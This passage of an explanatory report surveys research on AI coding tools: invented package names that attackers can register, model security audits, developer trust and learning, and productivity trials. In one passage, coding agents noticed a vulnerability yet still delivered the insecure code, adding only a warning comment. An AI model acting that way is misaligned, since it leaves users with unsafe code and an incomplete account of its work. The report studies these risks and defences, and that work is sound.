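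A name counted as invented only if no such package existed when the model answered. Churilov also had to allow for packages that code imports under a different name. Python programs load the image library Pillow with `import PIL`, for example, so a model that writes that line has made no mistake.

| Model | Invented share of all package mentions | In Python | In JavaScript | Answers with an invented package |
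|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4 mini has the highest rate in the first column and the lowest in the last because it returned no usable code for 31.5 percent of the questions.

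In 2024, invented packages made up an average of 5.2 percent of package mentions for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones. The open model in the new study, DeepSeek V3.2, is now level with the others, a large improvement. The commercial models have improved little, if at all; the best 2024 model already had a rate of 3.59 percent.

None of the five models is among the strongest of December 2026. Both Claude models ran without extended reasoning and GPT-5.4 mini ran with the minimum, so the rates may overstate what a programmer gets from a current model that reasons first. The newest models invent fewer function names than older ones, and the same may be true of packages, but this study cannot show whether it is. The rates could also be too low, because the questions have been public since January 2025 and the models may have trained on them. The study excluded agents that can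 look packages up.

The five models had 104 invented package names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are the most dangerous, because a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. More than half differ by one character from the name of a real package, so a programmer could easily mistake the invented name for the real one. Some are unavailable to attackers, though. Four of the npm names, for example, begin with a prefix reserved for an existing organisation.

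### Whether anyone registers the names

Churilov also found that 25 of 2,282 invented names, about 1 percent, had become real packages within roughly six months. He looked only at the registries' records for most of the 25, so it is not known how many are harmful. One had carried malware, which npm removed. Another was empty, and the publisher of a third described it as a reservation of the name.

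His list of the names shared by all five models was public by mistake from April 30 to November 7, which made it possible to test whether publication attracts attackers. In that time, 1 of the 104 names on the list was registered, as were 24 of the 2,178 unpublished names, a rate of about 1 percent in both groups. The groups were small, however, so the main comparison could have detected a rise from 1 percent to about 10.5 percent but nothing much smaller.

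The models suggested at least 23 other package names that had hosted malware before the study began. The registries had already removed the malware.

Any one answer poses little danger to a single programmer. A hundred answers like those in the study would contain about three invented packages. If 1 percent of invented names had since been registered, there would be about a 3 percent chance that at least one of the three now existed, and most such packages may be harmless. But attackers can register the names that models invent most often, which would make the risk higher than this average suggests, and they need only a few victims among millions of programmers.

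### Defences against bad packages

The simplest defence is to look up a package in the registry before installing it. Because a slopsquatted package will also appear there, the programmer should check how old the package is, who publishes it, and whether the library's own website gives the same name. Public databases such as OSV list packages known to be malicious. Churilov used creation dates and OSV to identify the package that had carried malware, but these checks did not show what was inside the 22 others that contained files.

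Projects that fix the exact version of each package, a practice called pinning, often record a checksum of each one too. If an attacker later takes over a package or replaces a file, the checksum no longer matches and the installation stops. Pinning does not protect the first installation, so if the programmer chose a malicious package then, the project will keep installing it.

Some companies protect the first installation with an approved list, which limits programmers to packages that somebody has examined. An invented name is not on the list, so the command fails with an error message even if an attacker has registered the name. Approved lists cause delays, because somebody has to examine each new package. Churilov did not test pinning or approved lists, and the case for both rests on how they work, not on measured results.

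Vulnerable code and invented packages both matter more with agents, which can install a package without anyone reading its name. A programmer can at least set the agent to ask before it installs anything new.

### Security review by a model

Models can also look for vulnerabilities. Deng and colleagues used them to audit 200 PHP applications. Two agents, one running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other GPT-5.3 Codex, each examined every application with two sets of security instructions. Removing duplicates from their 11,150 reports left 2,125 possible vulnerabilities. Another agent tried to exploit each one harmlessly and kept 1,287. Two of the researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 1,186.

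Almost half of the faults the auditing agents reported were not real, but among those that also passed the attempt at exploitation, 92 percent were. On Juice Shop, an application with a known set of deliberate faults, the method found 95.7 percent of them. Some of those faults may have been in the models' training data, so the rate on unfamiliar code could be lower.

Older scanners miss much more. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a test on code written by Copilot in which the CodeQL scanner found the weakness in 18 percent of the samples, while people found it in 74 percent.

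Asking an agent to review its own work is a much weaker check. Deng and colleagues went back to 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the fault, and gave an agent the same task again. They ran each task three times under eight conditions:

| Condition | Runs in which the vulnerability came back |
|---|---|
| Short request to GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.7% |
| The same, asking for code that is "ready for production" | 11.0% |
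| The same, with a ready-made set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| The same, asking for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| The same, asking the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

The request for a review prevented the fault in only four more runs out of 210, which could easily be chance. Asking for production-ready code more than halved the fault rate, even with no mention of security. Detailed technical instructions nearly doubled it, apparently because the agent followed them exactly and left out anything not in them. A programmer who writes a detailed specification should therefore include the security rules in it.

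In 90 of the 434 runs in which the vulnerability came back, the agent noted the risk while working but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix.

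## Whether developers catch the errors and understand the code

A warning comment, like those that Deng and colleagues' agents left beside insecure code, protects a project only if a developer reads and understands it. Most subtly wrong code comes without a warning, and whether it gets into the project depends on how readily developers accept a model's code and whether they know enough to tell when it is wrong.

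### Well-placed trust

A developer's trust in a tool is well placed if they rely on it in proportion to how often it is right on the task at hand. Researchers usually call this calibrated trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a stricter version from research on industrial automation, in which the trust must also be caused by the tool's reliability. A programmer who relies on a good model only because a friend recommended it would not meet that condition.

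Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 calls to NumPy right, but only 50 of 100 calls to a company's private library. Two programmers each accept 100 of these 200 calls unchecked. One accepts all the NumPy calls and checks the rest, which lets in 10 errors. The other accepts half of each kind, which lets in about 30. The first programmer relies on the model just as often but lets in fewer errors by checking the calls it is more likely to get wrong.

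Over-reliance means relying on a tool too much, and under-reliance means ignoring correct help. Both are behaviours, whereas trust in general is an attitude, so *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) measures trust with questionnaires and interviews, not with the share of suggestions that programmers accept. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that a questionnaire about trust in general can't show whether the trust is well placed, because that also depends on the tool's performance. Liking a tool is also different from trusting or relying on it, since a programmer can enjoy working with an assistant and still check every line it writes.

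### What developers report

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) asked about liking and trust separately. About 60 percent of respondents were favourable towards AI tools, but only 33 percent trusted their accuracy and 46 percent distrusted it. At least a quarter of respondents must therefore have liked the tools without trusting them. Stack Overflow also asked which problems people had met:

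| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Solutions that are "almost right, but not quite" | 66.0% |
| Debugging AI-generated code takes more time | 45.2% |
| Less confidence in their own problem-solving | 20.0% |
| Hard to understand how or why the code works | 16.3% |
| No problems so far | 4.0% |

The 66 percent is the share of people who had met almost-right solutions, so it doesn't measure how often solutions were almost right. The percentages also include the 23.5 percent of respondents who said they don't use AI regularly.

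Published figures for trust in 2025 vary. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) quotes a Stack Overflow analysis that gives 29 percent, and the company's 2026 results page gives 31 percent. On the 2025 results page, 3.1 percent answered "highly trust" and 29.6 percent "somewhat trust", a total of about 33 percent.

In 2026 Stack Overflow changed the question. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) lets respondents say when they trust the output:

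| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

Stack Overflow's 2025 and 2026 figures for trust in AI aren't comparable, because somebody who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could easily have chosen the top answer in 2026 without changing their mind. Stack Overflow reports a huge increase in trust, to 87 percent, by adding up every answer that includes some trust. Favourable views, which the two surveys measured more similarly, rose from 60 to 62 percent.

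The new answers come closer to well-placed trust because people can adjust their trust to the task, but the word "easily" is the weak point. The function that splits a restaurant bill is easy to check by dividing 900 cents among three people, and it passes that check.

People who use AI more also think better of it. Stack Overflow found that 71 percent of daily users were favourable. In its smaller survey from March 2026, 47 percent of weekly users and 38 percent of daily users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI. Experience may build trust, or people who distrust the tools may use them less. Since no survey recorded how often the tools were right for each respondent, nobody can tell from these figures who trusted them too much or too little.

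### Reviewing a model's answers

Experiments can show more, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. In an early one, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Kabir and colleagues found incorrect information in 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. When 12 programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones, they overlooked the errors in ChatGPT's answers 39 percent of the time. The 52 percent figure is now out of date. The 39 percent figure may be less so, because it depends on the readers as much as on the model, but it comes from only 12 people. Similarly, Perry and colleagues found that people with an assistant were more likely to think their code was secure.

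*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied the same tendency outside programming. Most participants followed the assistant's advice from the first question on. By the last round, participants who had received no feedback on its accuracy switched to its answer 89 percent of the time if they had been unsure of their own, and 44 percent of the time if they had been confident. Reliance fell to about chance only among confident participants who had also learned that the assistant kept getting things wrong.

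Programmers get that kind of feedback when code crashes, but not when a poll shows its options in the wrong order, until somebody notices. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites an observation of 22 professional data analysts, who began by checking what the tool had done and considered whether the result made sense only after something looked odd. Its review of earlier work also mentions that explanations can make people rely on an AI whether or not it is right, and that making people work on the task before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance but takes more effort.

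#### Does it matter who wrote the code?

Reviewers may also judge code by its author. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from late 2025 in which 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained two to four planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether the description of each piece said its author was a junior or a very senior engineer, and whether it said the author had used AI.

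The AI label made no detectable difference to how reviewers rated the code or its author, but reviewers rated identical code as slightly worse in quality, readability and security if it supposedly came from a junior engineer. Nearly all of the participants used AI to write code themselves, which may explain why the AI label didn't lower their ratings. An earlier study at a Chinese technology company, which Butler and colleagues cite, found that reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9 percent less competent, and that reviewers who had not adopted AI accounted for the difference. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have missed the AI label, since it was just part of the description.

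*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) found the opposite, under-reliance, among 111 master's students and 14 professionals who chose between patches for security faults. When participants learned that a language model had written the patch they had picked, they tended to switch to a human-made one, regardless of technical merit. Knowing that a model wrote a patch can be a good reason to inspect it more closely, for example by checking the checksum in an OpenSSL update, but it is a poor substitute for inspecting it.

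Neither result shows whether reviewers miss more bugs in a model's code than in a person's. Butler and colleagues collected ratings and counted comments, but did not measure how many of the planted bugs people found. Some participants left no comments, even on code with planted bugs, until the researchers required at least one.

### The Trio trial

Catching an error takes knowledge as well as attention, and developers often ask a model for help because a library is new to them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of what developers learn about a new library when an assistant helps them use it. Shen and Tamkin did the work at Anthropic, but the assistant ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

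The library was Trio, which Python programmers use for asynchronous programming, where a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a server. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 developers through a crowd-work platform and paid each $150. All wrote Python at least weekly, and none had used Trio. Anthropic describes the group as mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience.

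After a short warm-up without AI, the developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and the other was to fetch records and handle missing ones. Everyone got written instructions and could search the web. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant that could read their code and write a complete solution if asked. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as they could.

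Participants then took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, without AI. It covered seven concepts from the two tasks. They had to find bugs, read code and explain ideas, but not write code.

| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | 50% | 67% |
| Average time on the tasks | About 23 minutes | About 25 minutes |
| Finished both tasks | 26 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
| Errors met while coding (median) | 1 | 3 |

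The two-minute difference in time could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The difference in scores probably isn't (p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin express it as an effect size, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary:

d = (average without − average with) / standard deviation = 0.738

If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the group without the assistant would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 70 percent of the time. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percent of the total, slightly less than the 17 percent that the paper and Anthropic report.

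The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin suspect that people learned from the errors they ran into. In Trio, for example, a call that pauses the program needs the word `await` in front of it. Without it, the pause never happens, and Python prints only a warning. People without the assistant ran into such errors more often and had to work out what they meant. The explanation is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned the breakdown by question type in advance, so that breakdown is weaker evidence than the overall score.

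#### Ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant into six patterns:

| What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts, and wrote and debugged the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
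| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking the assistant to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the group without an assistant. The other twelve averaged 33 percent. The people who had the assistant write everything were the fastest, while those who kept sending it their errors were slow and learned least. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it took longer and didn't raise scores.

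Asking for an explanation takes only a few minutes, but the table is weak evidence that it helps, because Shen and Tamkin assigned the assistant at random, not the way of using it. People who already half understood asynchronous programming may have asked better questions and would have done well anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the 86 percent comes from two people.

#### How much weight the trial can bear

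With 26 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the loss between about 1 and 7 points out of 27, so it could be negligible or larger than the one measured. The quiz immediately followed the tasks, and the participants had no reason to care about Trio after that day. The trial measured how well people learned something new, not whether they lost skills they already had.

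The assistant was a chat tool with an old model. A current agent would probably have finished both tasks in a few minutes, so the finding on time has little bearing on today's tools. Shen and Tamkin didn't test agents, but they expect them to make the learning loss worse, because people at least have to think about the problem when they write a question for a chat tool. The software engineer Sean Goedecke (*How does AI impact skill formation?*) questions whether the trial proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers concluded. The trial didn't show that AI made people slower, since those with the assistant were, if anything, a little faster.

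The closest thing to a replication supports the finding on learning. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave first-year computer science students three short tasks in C, with either ChatGPT-4.5 or a web search without AI. They analysed the results of 55 students. Three markers graded the students' answers to ten open questions without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

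| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the coding tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the submitted code students called their own | 45% | 81% |

The students with ChatGPT handed in better programs but remembered less about them. The gap in recall was still there two days later, which partly addresses the objection to an immediate quiz, though two days is still a short time. The participants were beginners working on introductory tasks, so the study tests the same idea on different people rather than repeating the earlier trial.

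Other studies point to a smaller effect or none. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) pooled 23 studies of programming in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* and found no significant effect on learning. Their estimate was slightly positive (0.14 standard deviations, with a range from −0.18 to 0.47). This average can hide large differences between ways of using the tools.

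*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except for users who were on the rosters of elite competitions. Perhaps the strongest programmers use AI to practise more, while others use it to practise less. The study was observational, so it can't confirm this explanation.

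### Checking and the skill that delegation erodes

Shen and Tamkin's worry goes beyond one library. Developers who delegate their coding still have to supervise it, and they may be losing the ability to do so. The argument has four premises:

1. Models write code with faults that static checks and the available tests miss.
2. Catching those faults takes a person who understands the code.
3. People acquire that understanding by writing and debugging code themselves.
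4. Delegating the work to a model takes away the practice.

If all four hold, developers become worse at checking as they hand over more code that needs it.

There is strong evidence that faults slip past tests, even with 2026 models. The evidence that practice matters is weaker. In the Trio trial, people who struggled with errors did better on debugging questions, and people who delegated everything did badly. But nobody asked them to review a model's code, so it is an inference that people with low quiz scores would miss more bugs. How much practice developers lose also depends on how they use the tools, since those who ask for explanations or write the difficult parts by hand still get some. The loss is more worrying for beginners than for developers with twenty years of debugging experience. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, a fifth of respondents said they had become less confident in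 their own problem-solving, though this doesn't show that they had lost skill.

The main reply is that a person doesn't have to do the checking. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people reading a list of changes on a screen are badly placed to find the errors in AI-written code and can't keep up with the volume. It proposes that an independent agent review each change and call in a person only if the agent is unsure or the change exceeds a set risk threshold.

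Reviewing agents have become good enough to make merging code without human review a serious proposal. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested them on two kinds of bug from real projects, those that people caught before merging the code and those that people found only afterwards. The five most important findings from Claude Opus 5 included 79.6 percent of the first kind and 64.2 percent of the second, an average of 71.9 percent. Human reviewers score 50 percent on the benchmark, but this doesn't measure their ability, because the bugs were chosen so that people had caught all of the first kind and none of the second. For the same reason, the 82.1 percent for people and agents together is just the average of 100 and 64.2.

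The agent found almost two thirds of the bugs that reviewers had let through, but missed a fifth of the ones they had caught. Agents did worse on large industrial codebases. The benchmark omits bugs that nobody has found yet, which are likely to include subtly wrong code.

Agents may have an advantage in finding subtle errors of logic. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that agents find with the bugs that maintainers fix. Maintainers mostly dealt with visible failures and with code that didn't match its description, while agents more often found logic errors that make a program subtly wrong. Only about 7 percent of the agents' findings matched a bug that maintainers had fixed. Many of the others seem to have been real, but agents also did the validation, so that result needs some caution.

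How much a second reviewing agent helps depends on whether its mistakes are independent of the first's. If each independently misses 28 percent of the bugs, only about 8 percent get past both, but the second adds nothing if it has the same blind spots as the first. Models learn from much the same public code, and some invent the same package names. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, asking an agent to review its own changes hardly reduced the number of vulnerabilities. A different model is probably a better reviewer than the one that wrote the code, but their mistakes may still overlap.

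Tests can also catch errors, and a computer runs them the same way every time. But somebody still has to decide what the right answer is, and the specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for Ma and colleagues were often incomplete. An agent that has misunderstood the task can write a test that confirms the misunderstanding, and a reviewing agent that misunderstands it in the same way would have no reason to alert anyone.

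However, knowing the right answer doesn't always take programming skill. The club's secretary found the gap in the age chart without reading any code. This weakens the second premise for faults that show up in the results. The premise holds better for security faults, such as the login page that never checked a password, because honest users see nothing wrong.

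## Whether the help saves time

Checking a model's code takes time, and so does repairing it. The usual argument that the help saves time anyway has three premises:

1. A model produces code faster than a person does.
2. Producing code is what limits how soon a task is finished.
3. Prompting, checking and repairing don't use up the time saved.

If all three conditions hold, the task takes less time. The first is hardly disputed, since a model can write in seconds a function that takes a person ten minutes to type. The other two depend on the task, the person and the tool.

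### What faster coding is worth

Suppose that writing code is 30 percent of the work on a new feature. The rest goes into finding out what people want, reading the existing code, testing, reviewing and talking to colleagues. If writing code is a share f of the work and becomes s times as fast, then

new time / old time = (1 − f) + f / s

With f = 0.3 and s = 2, the new time is 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 of the old, so the whole job takes 15 percent less time. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains when one part of it runs faster. These are the savings for two values of f:

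| Writing code as a share of the work | Twice as fast | Five times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 24% | 30% |
| 60% | 30% | 48% | 60% |

Estimates of the share for professional developers usually fall between a quarter and a third. Someone who builds a small program alone, for their own use, may be closer to the second row. Coding agents also search the project, run tests and fix errors, so they speed up more of the work than a completion tool does.

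If a developer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, doubling the speed of that work frees six hours. If explaining tasks to the model, reading its code and repairing it takes more than six extra hours, the developer ends up slower than before.

### The early trials

The best-known early result comes from a trial of GitHub Copilot that Peng and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 95 programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible and gave Copilot to about half of them, chosen at random. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56 percent less than the 161 minutes the others took. The task was new, self-contained and finished once the program passed its tests, so writing code was nearly all of the work. Most of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

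Cui and colleagues later ran field experiments with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in which randomly chosen developers got access to Copilot. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), which reviews both studies, reports that access in the field experiments increased output by 26 percent on average, with larger gains for recent hires. The researchers counted pull requests, so the figure measures finished changes, not hours saved.

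 The researchers counted pull requests, so the figure measures finished changes, not hours saved.

Both studies tested Copilot when it mainly completed lines, not today's agents. It is also unclear who gains most. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, contrasts the larger gains for newcomers with a report by the consultancy McKinsey in which less-experienced developers were slower with AI than without it. In the Trio trial, where the assistant was a chat tool, the difference in time was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

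### Slower while feeling faster

METR ran a different kind of trial in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When allowed AI, most used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Developers in a METR study took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

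The programmer Simon Willison suspected that a learning curve explained the slowdown, because 56 percent of the participants had never used Cursor before. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience in it did get faster. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that developers in some studies that found a speedup had no more experience with their tools than METR's participants, over 90 percent of whom had reasonable experience with prompting. He added that heavy users of AI might become worse at working without it, which would make the tools look more helpful in a trial like this one.

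The setting probably matters more. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code. They slowed down more on the tasks they knew best, where a model could add little. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the model's suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. METR listed five factors that probably contributed to the slowdown and nine more that it could not rule out.

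METR's study had 16 developers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Its estimate ranges from 2 to 39 percent more time with AI, and a quarter of the participants got faster. The tools are also long out of date. The developers thought AI had saved them time when on average it had slowed them down, and this may be a more lasting result, because most evidence on time savings comes from asking people. In a 2025 survey by Google's DORA team, which studies how organisations deliver software, more than 80 percent of the nearly 5,000 respondents said that AI had raised their productivity, according to Scientific American.

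### The follow-up that METR called unreliable

People still cite the 19 percent, sometimes as if METR had confirmed it in 2026. It did not. METR (2026) reported in February on a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and the raw results pointed towards a speedup:

| Developers | Change in time when METR allowed AI | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
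| 10 of the same people, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new people, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR may have added to the confusion by writing of "a speedup of -18%". The minus sign means less time, but a hurried reader could take the phrase for a slowdown.

Both new ranges include no effect, but METR's main concern about its data was that some developers and tasks were missing. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

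Suppose AI saves 5 percent of the time on six of a developer's tasks and 50 percent on the other four. If all ten tasks are equally long, the average saving is 23 percent. If the developer submits only the first six to an experiment, the measured saving will be 5 percent.

It was harder to tell which way other problems may have skewed the results. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably kept some people away. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. People who ran an agent often did something else while it worked, so they could not easily say how long the task had taken. Some also told METR that the quality of the result differed depending on whether AI was allowed.

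METR concluded that AI had "likely accelerated open-source developers" by late 2025. It said its estimate of the speedup was probably a lower bound, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how large the speedup was.

An independent reanalysis of the published data puts the overall time saving at about 6 percent. The saving was 12 percent on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the rest. The developer who gained most saved about 25 percent. The analyst then made the deliberately generous assumption that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable in the data, which raised the estimate to about 20 percent. The analysis didn't estimate the uncertainty in any of these numbers, but it suggests that the missing tasks could plausibly hide a moderate speedup, at least with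 the tools of late 2025.

A better trial would be hard to design. METR could assign developers, instead of tasks, to the AI and no-AI groups, but those who rely on AI most would be the most likely to decline. It could give everyone the same task, as the 2023 trial did, but then nobody would be working on a project they know.

### Tasks that agents finish alone

The agents of late 2026 do much more of a task than the tools in any of these trials did. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete, without human help, the research tasks that OpenAI's staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

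The agents' success depended heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models.

A success rate is not yet a time saving. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and briefing the agent and checking its work takes h hours. If the person has to do the whole task by hand whenever the agent fails, the expected time is

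h + (1 − p) · T

This is less than T as long as h is below p · T. For a three-hour task, the person can therefore afford the following amounts of briefing and checking:

| Chance that the agent succeeds | Most time the person can spend on briefing and checking |
|---|---|
| 25% | 45 minutes |
| 46% | 83 minutes |
| 79% | 142 minutes |

Few three-hour tasks need 83 minutes of briefing and checking, so by this estimate the typical task in OpenAI's middle band is worth handing to the agent. Delegating looks better still because failed attempts often leave something useful behind and the person can do other work while the agent runs. The formula also assumes the person can tell a success from a failure. A subtly wrong result that passes as a success adds no time that day but may take a lot of time to fix later.

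OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March may not come only from better agents. OpenAI also sells the agents, and its staff use them more heavily than almost anyone. The median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. Asked a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the agents. That shows how much they value the agents, but METR's developers also valued tools that were slowing them down.

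### More code, a little more software

Saving one person's time on one task doesn't guarantee that a company finishes more software. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) quotes a developer who noticed that one person's speed "can slow down the entire project team", because colleagues have to review and maintain the extra code. Claims about what share of a company's code AI now writes don't show whether it saves time because, as *Vibe Coding* points out, they measure volume, not value for the time spent.

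Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. These are the results for people who had adopted completion, then agents that work alongside the developer, and finally agents that work unattended:

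| What the researchers counted | Output as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every step towards something a user could install. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines what arrives from the stage before, x, with human effort, h. If the two count equally, a stage produces

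y = (½ · x^ρ + ½ · h^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ depends on how easily one input can replace the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ). The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If x and h both start at 1 and x doubles, y rises to only 1.21. Even with unlimited incoming code, y would never exceed 1.26, because somebody still has to review the code and decide what to release. This report uses equal weights for simplicity, so the exact ceiling is only an illustration.

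People who adopt a new tool may be about to start a busy period anyway, which would inflate all of these multiples. The researchers guarded against that by matching people on earlier activity and by repeating the analysis with coding tools that don't use AI. They could not measure software quality directly, and their data mostly leave out company software that never appears on GitHub. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew after mid-2025, but total use of new apps did not.

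Company records fill part of that gap. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The August version of the paper covers 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare the change in each firm after adoption with the change over the same months in firms that had not yet adopted them. If pull requests rose by 40 percent in the adopting firms and by 10 percent in the others, this method would attribute 30 percentage points of the increase to the tools.

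After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues, which are tasks whose code has gone into use. The increase in resolved issues was small and not statistically significant, and they could rule out one above 12 percent. The tasks had not become bigger, judging by how long a statistical model predicted they would take. The researchers also found no significant change in the number of people the firms employed.

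*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports on a November update that covers 655 firms, with data to August 2026. After firms adopted agents, pull requests were up 35.7 percent and resolved issues were up 13.7 percent, though the researchers call the second increase borderline. "More code but no more software" was a fair summary of the August version, but the newer data suggest that well under half of the extra code turns into extra finished work.

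*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that agents sped up development meaningfully only in projects that had not used AI before, while code complexity and the number of warnings from automatic checks rose in all the projects.

### The queue for review

Chen and Stratton trace the shortfall to code review, which slowed after firms adopted agents. In the November version of their paper, the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1 percent. Changes waited 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer, reviewers took 58.5 percent longer to review them, and each change received 38.6 percent more comments.

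Some of this would happen even if the code were as good as before, because queues grow faster than the work that feeds them. If changes arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, a standard formula gives the average time from submission to the end of the review:

time = 1 / (changes a reviewer can handle per day − changes that arrive per day)

A reviewer who can handle ten changes a day and receives seven takes a third of a day on average to return each one. If nine arrive, the average is a full day, so 29 percent more changes triple the turnaround time. In practice, firms limit this delay by moving people from writing code to reviewing it. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on writing code fell by 22.7 percent and labour spent on review rose by 43.4 percent.

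Hiring more reviewers helps less than it might, because 82.8 percent of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. Although 79.1 percent of the firms had AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing. In the researchers' five-year simulation, software output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 if review stays as slow as it is, and by 341.4 percent if review speeds up as much as coding. The model is simple, so the projection is mainly useful for showing how much output depends on review.

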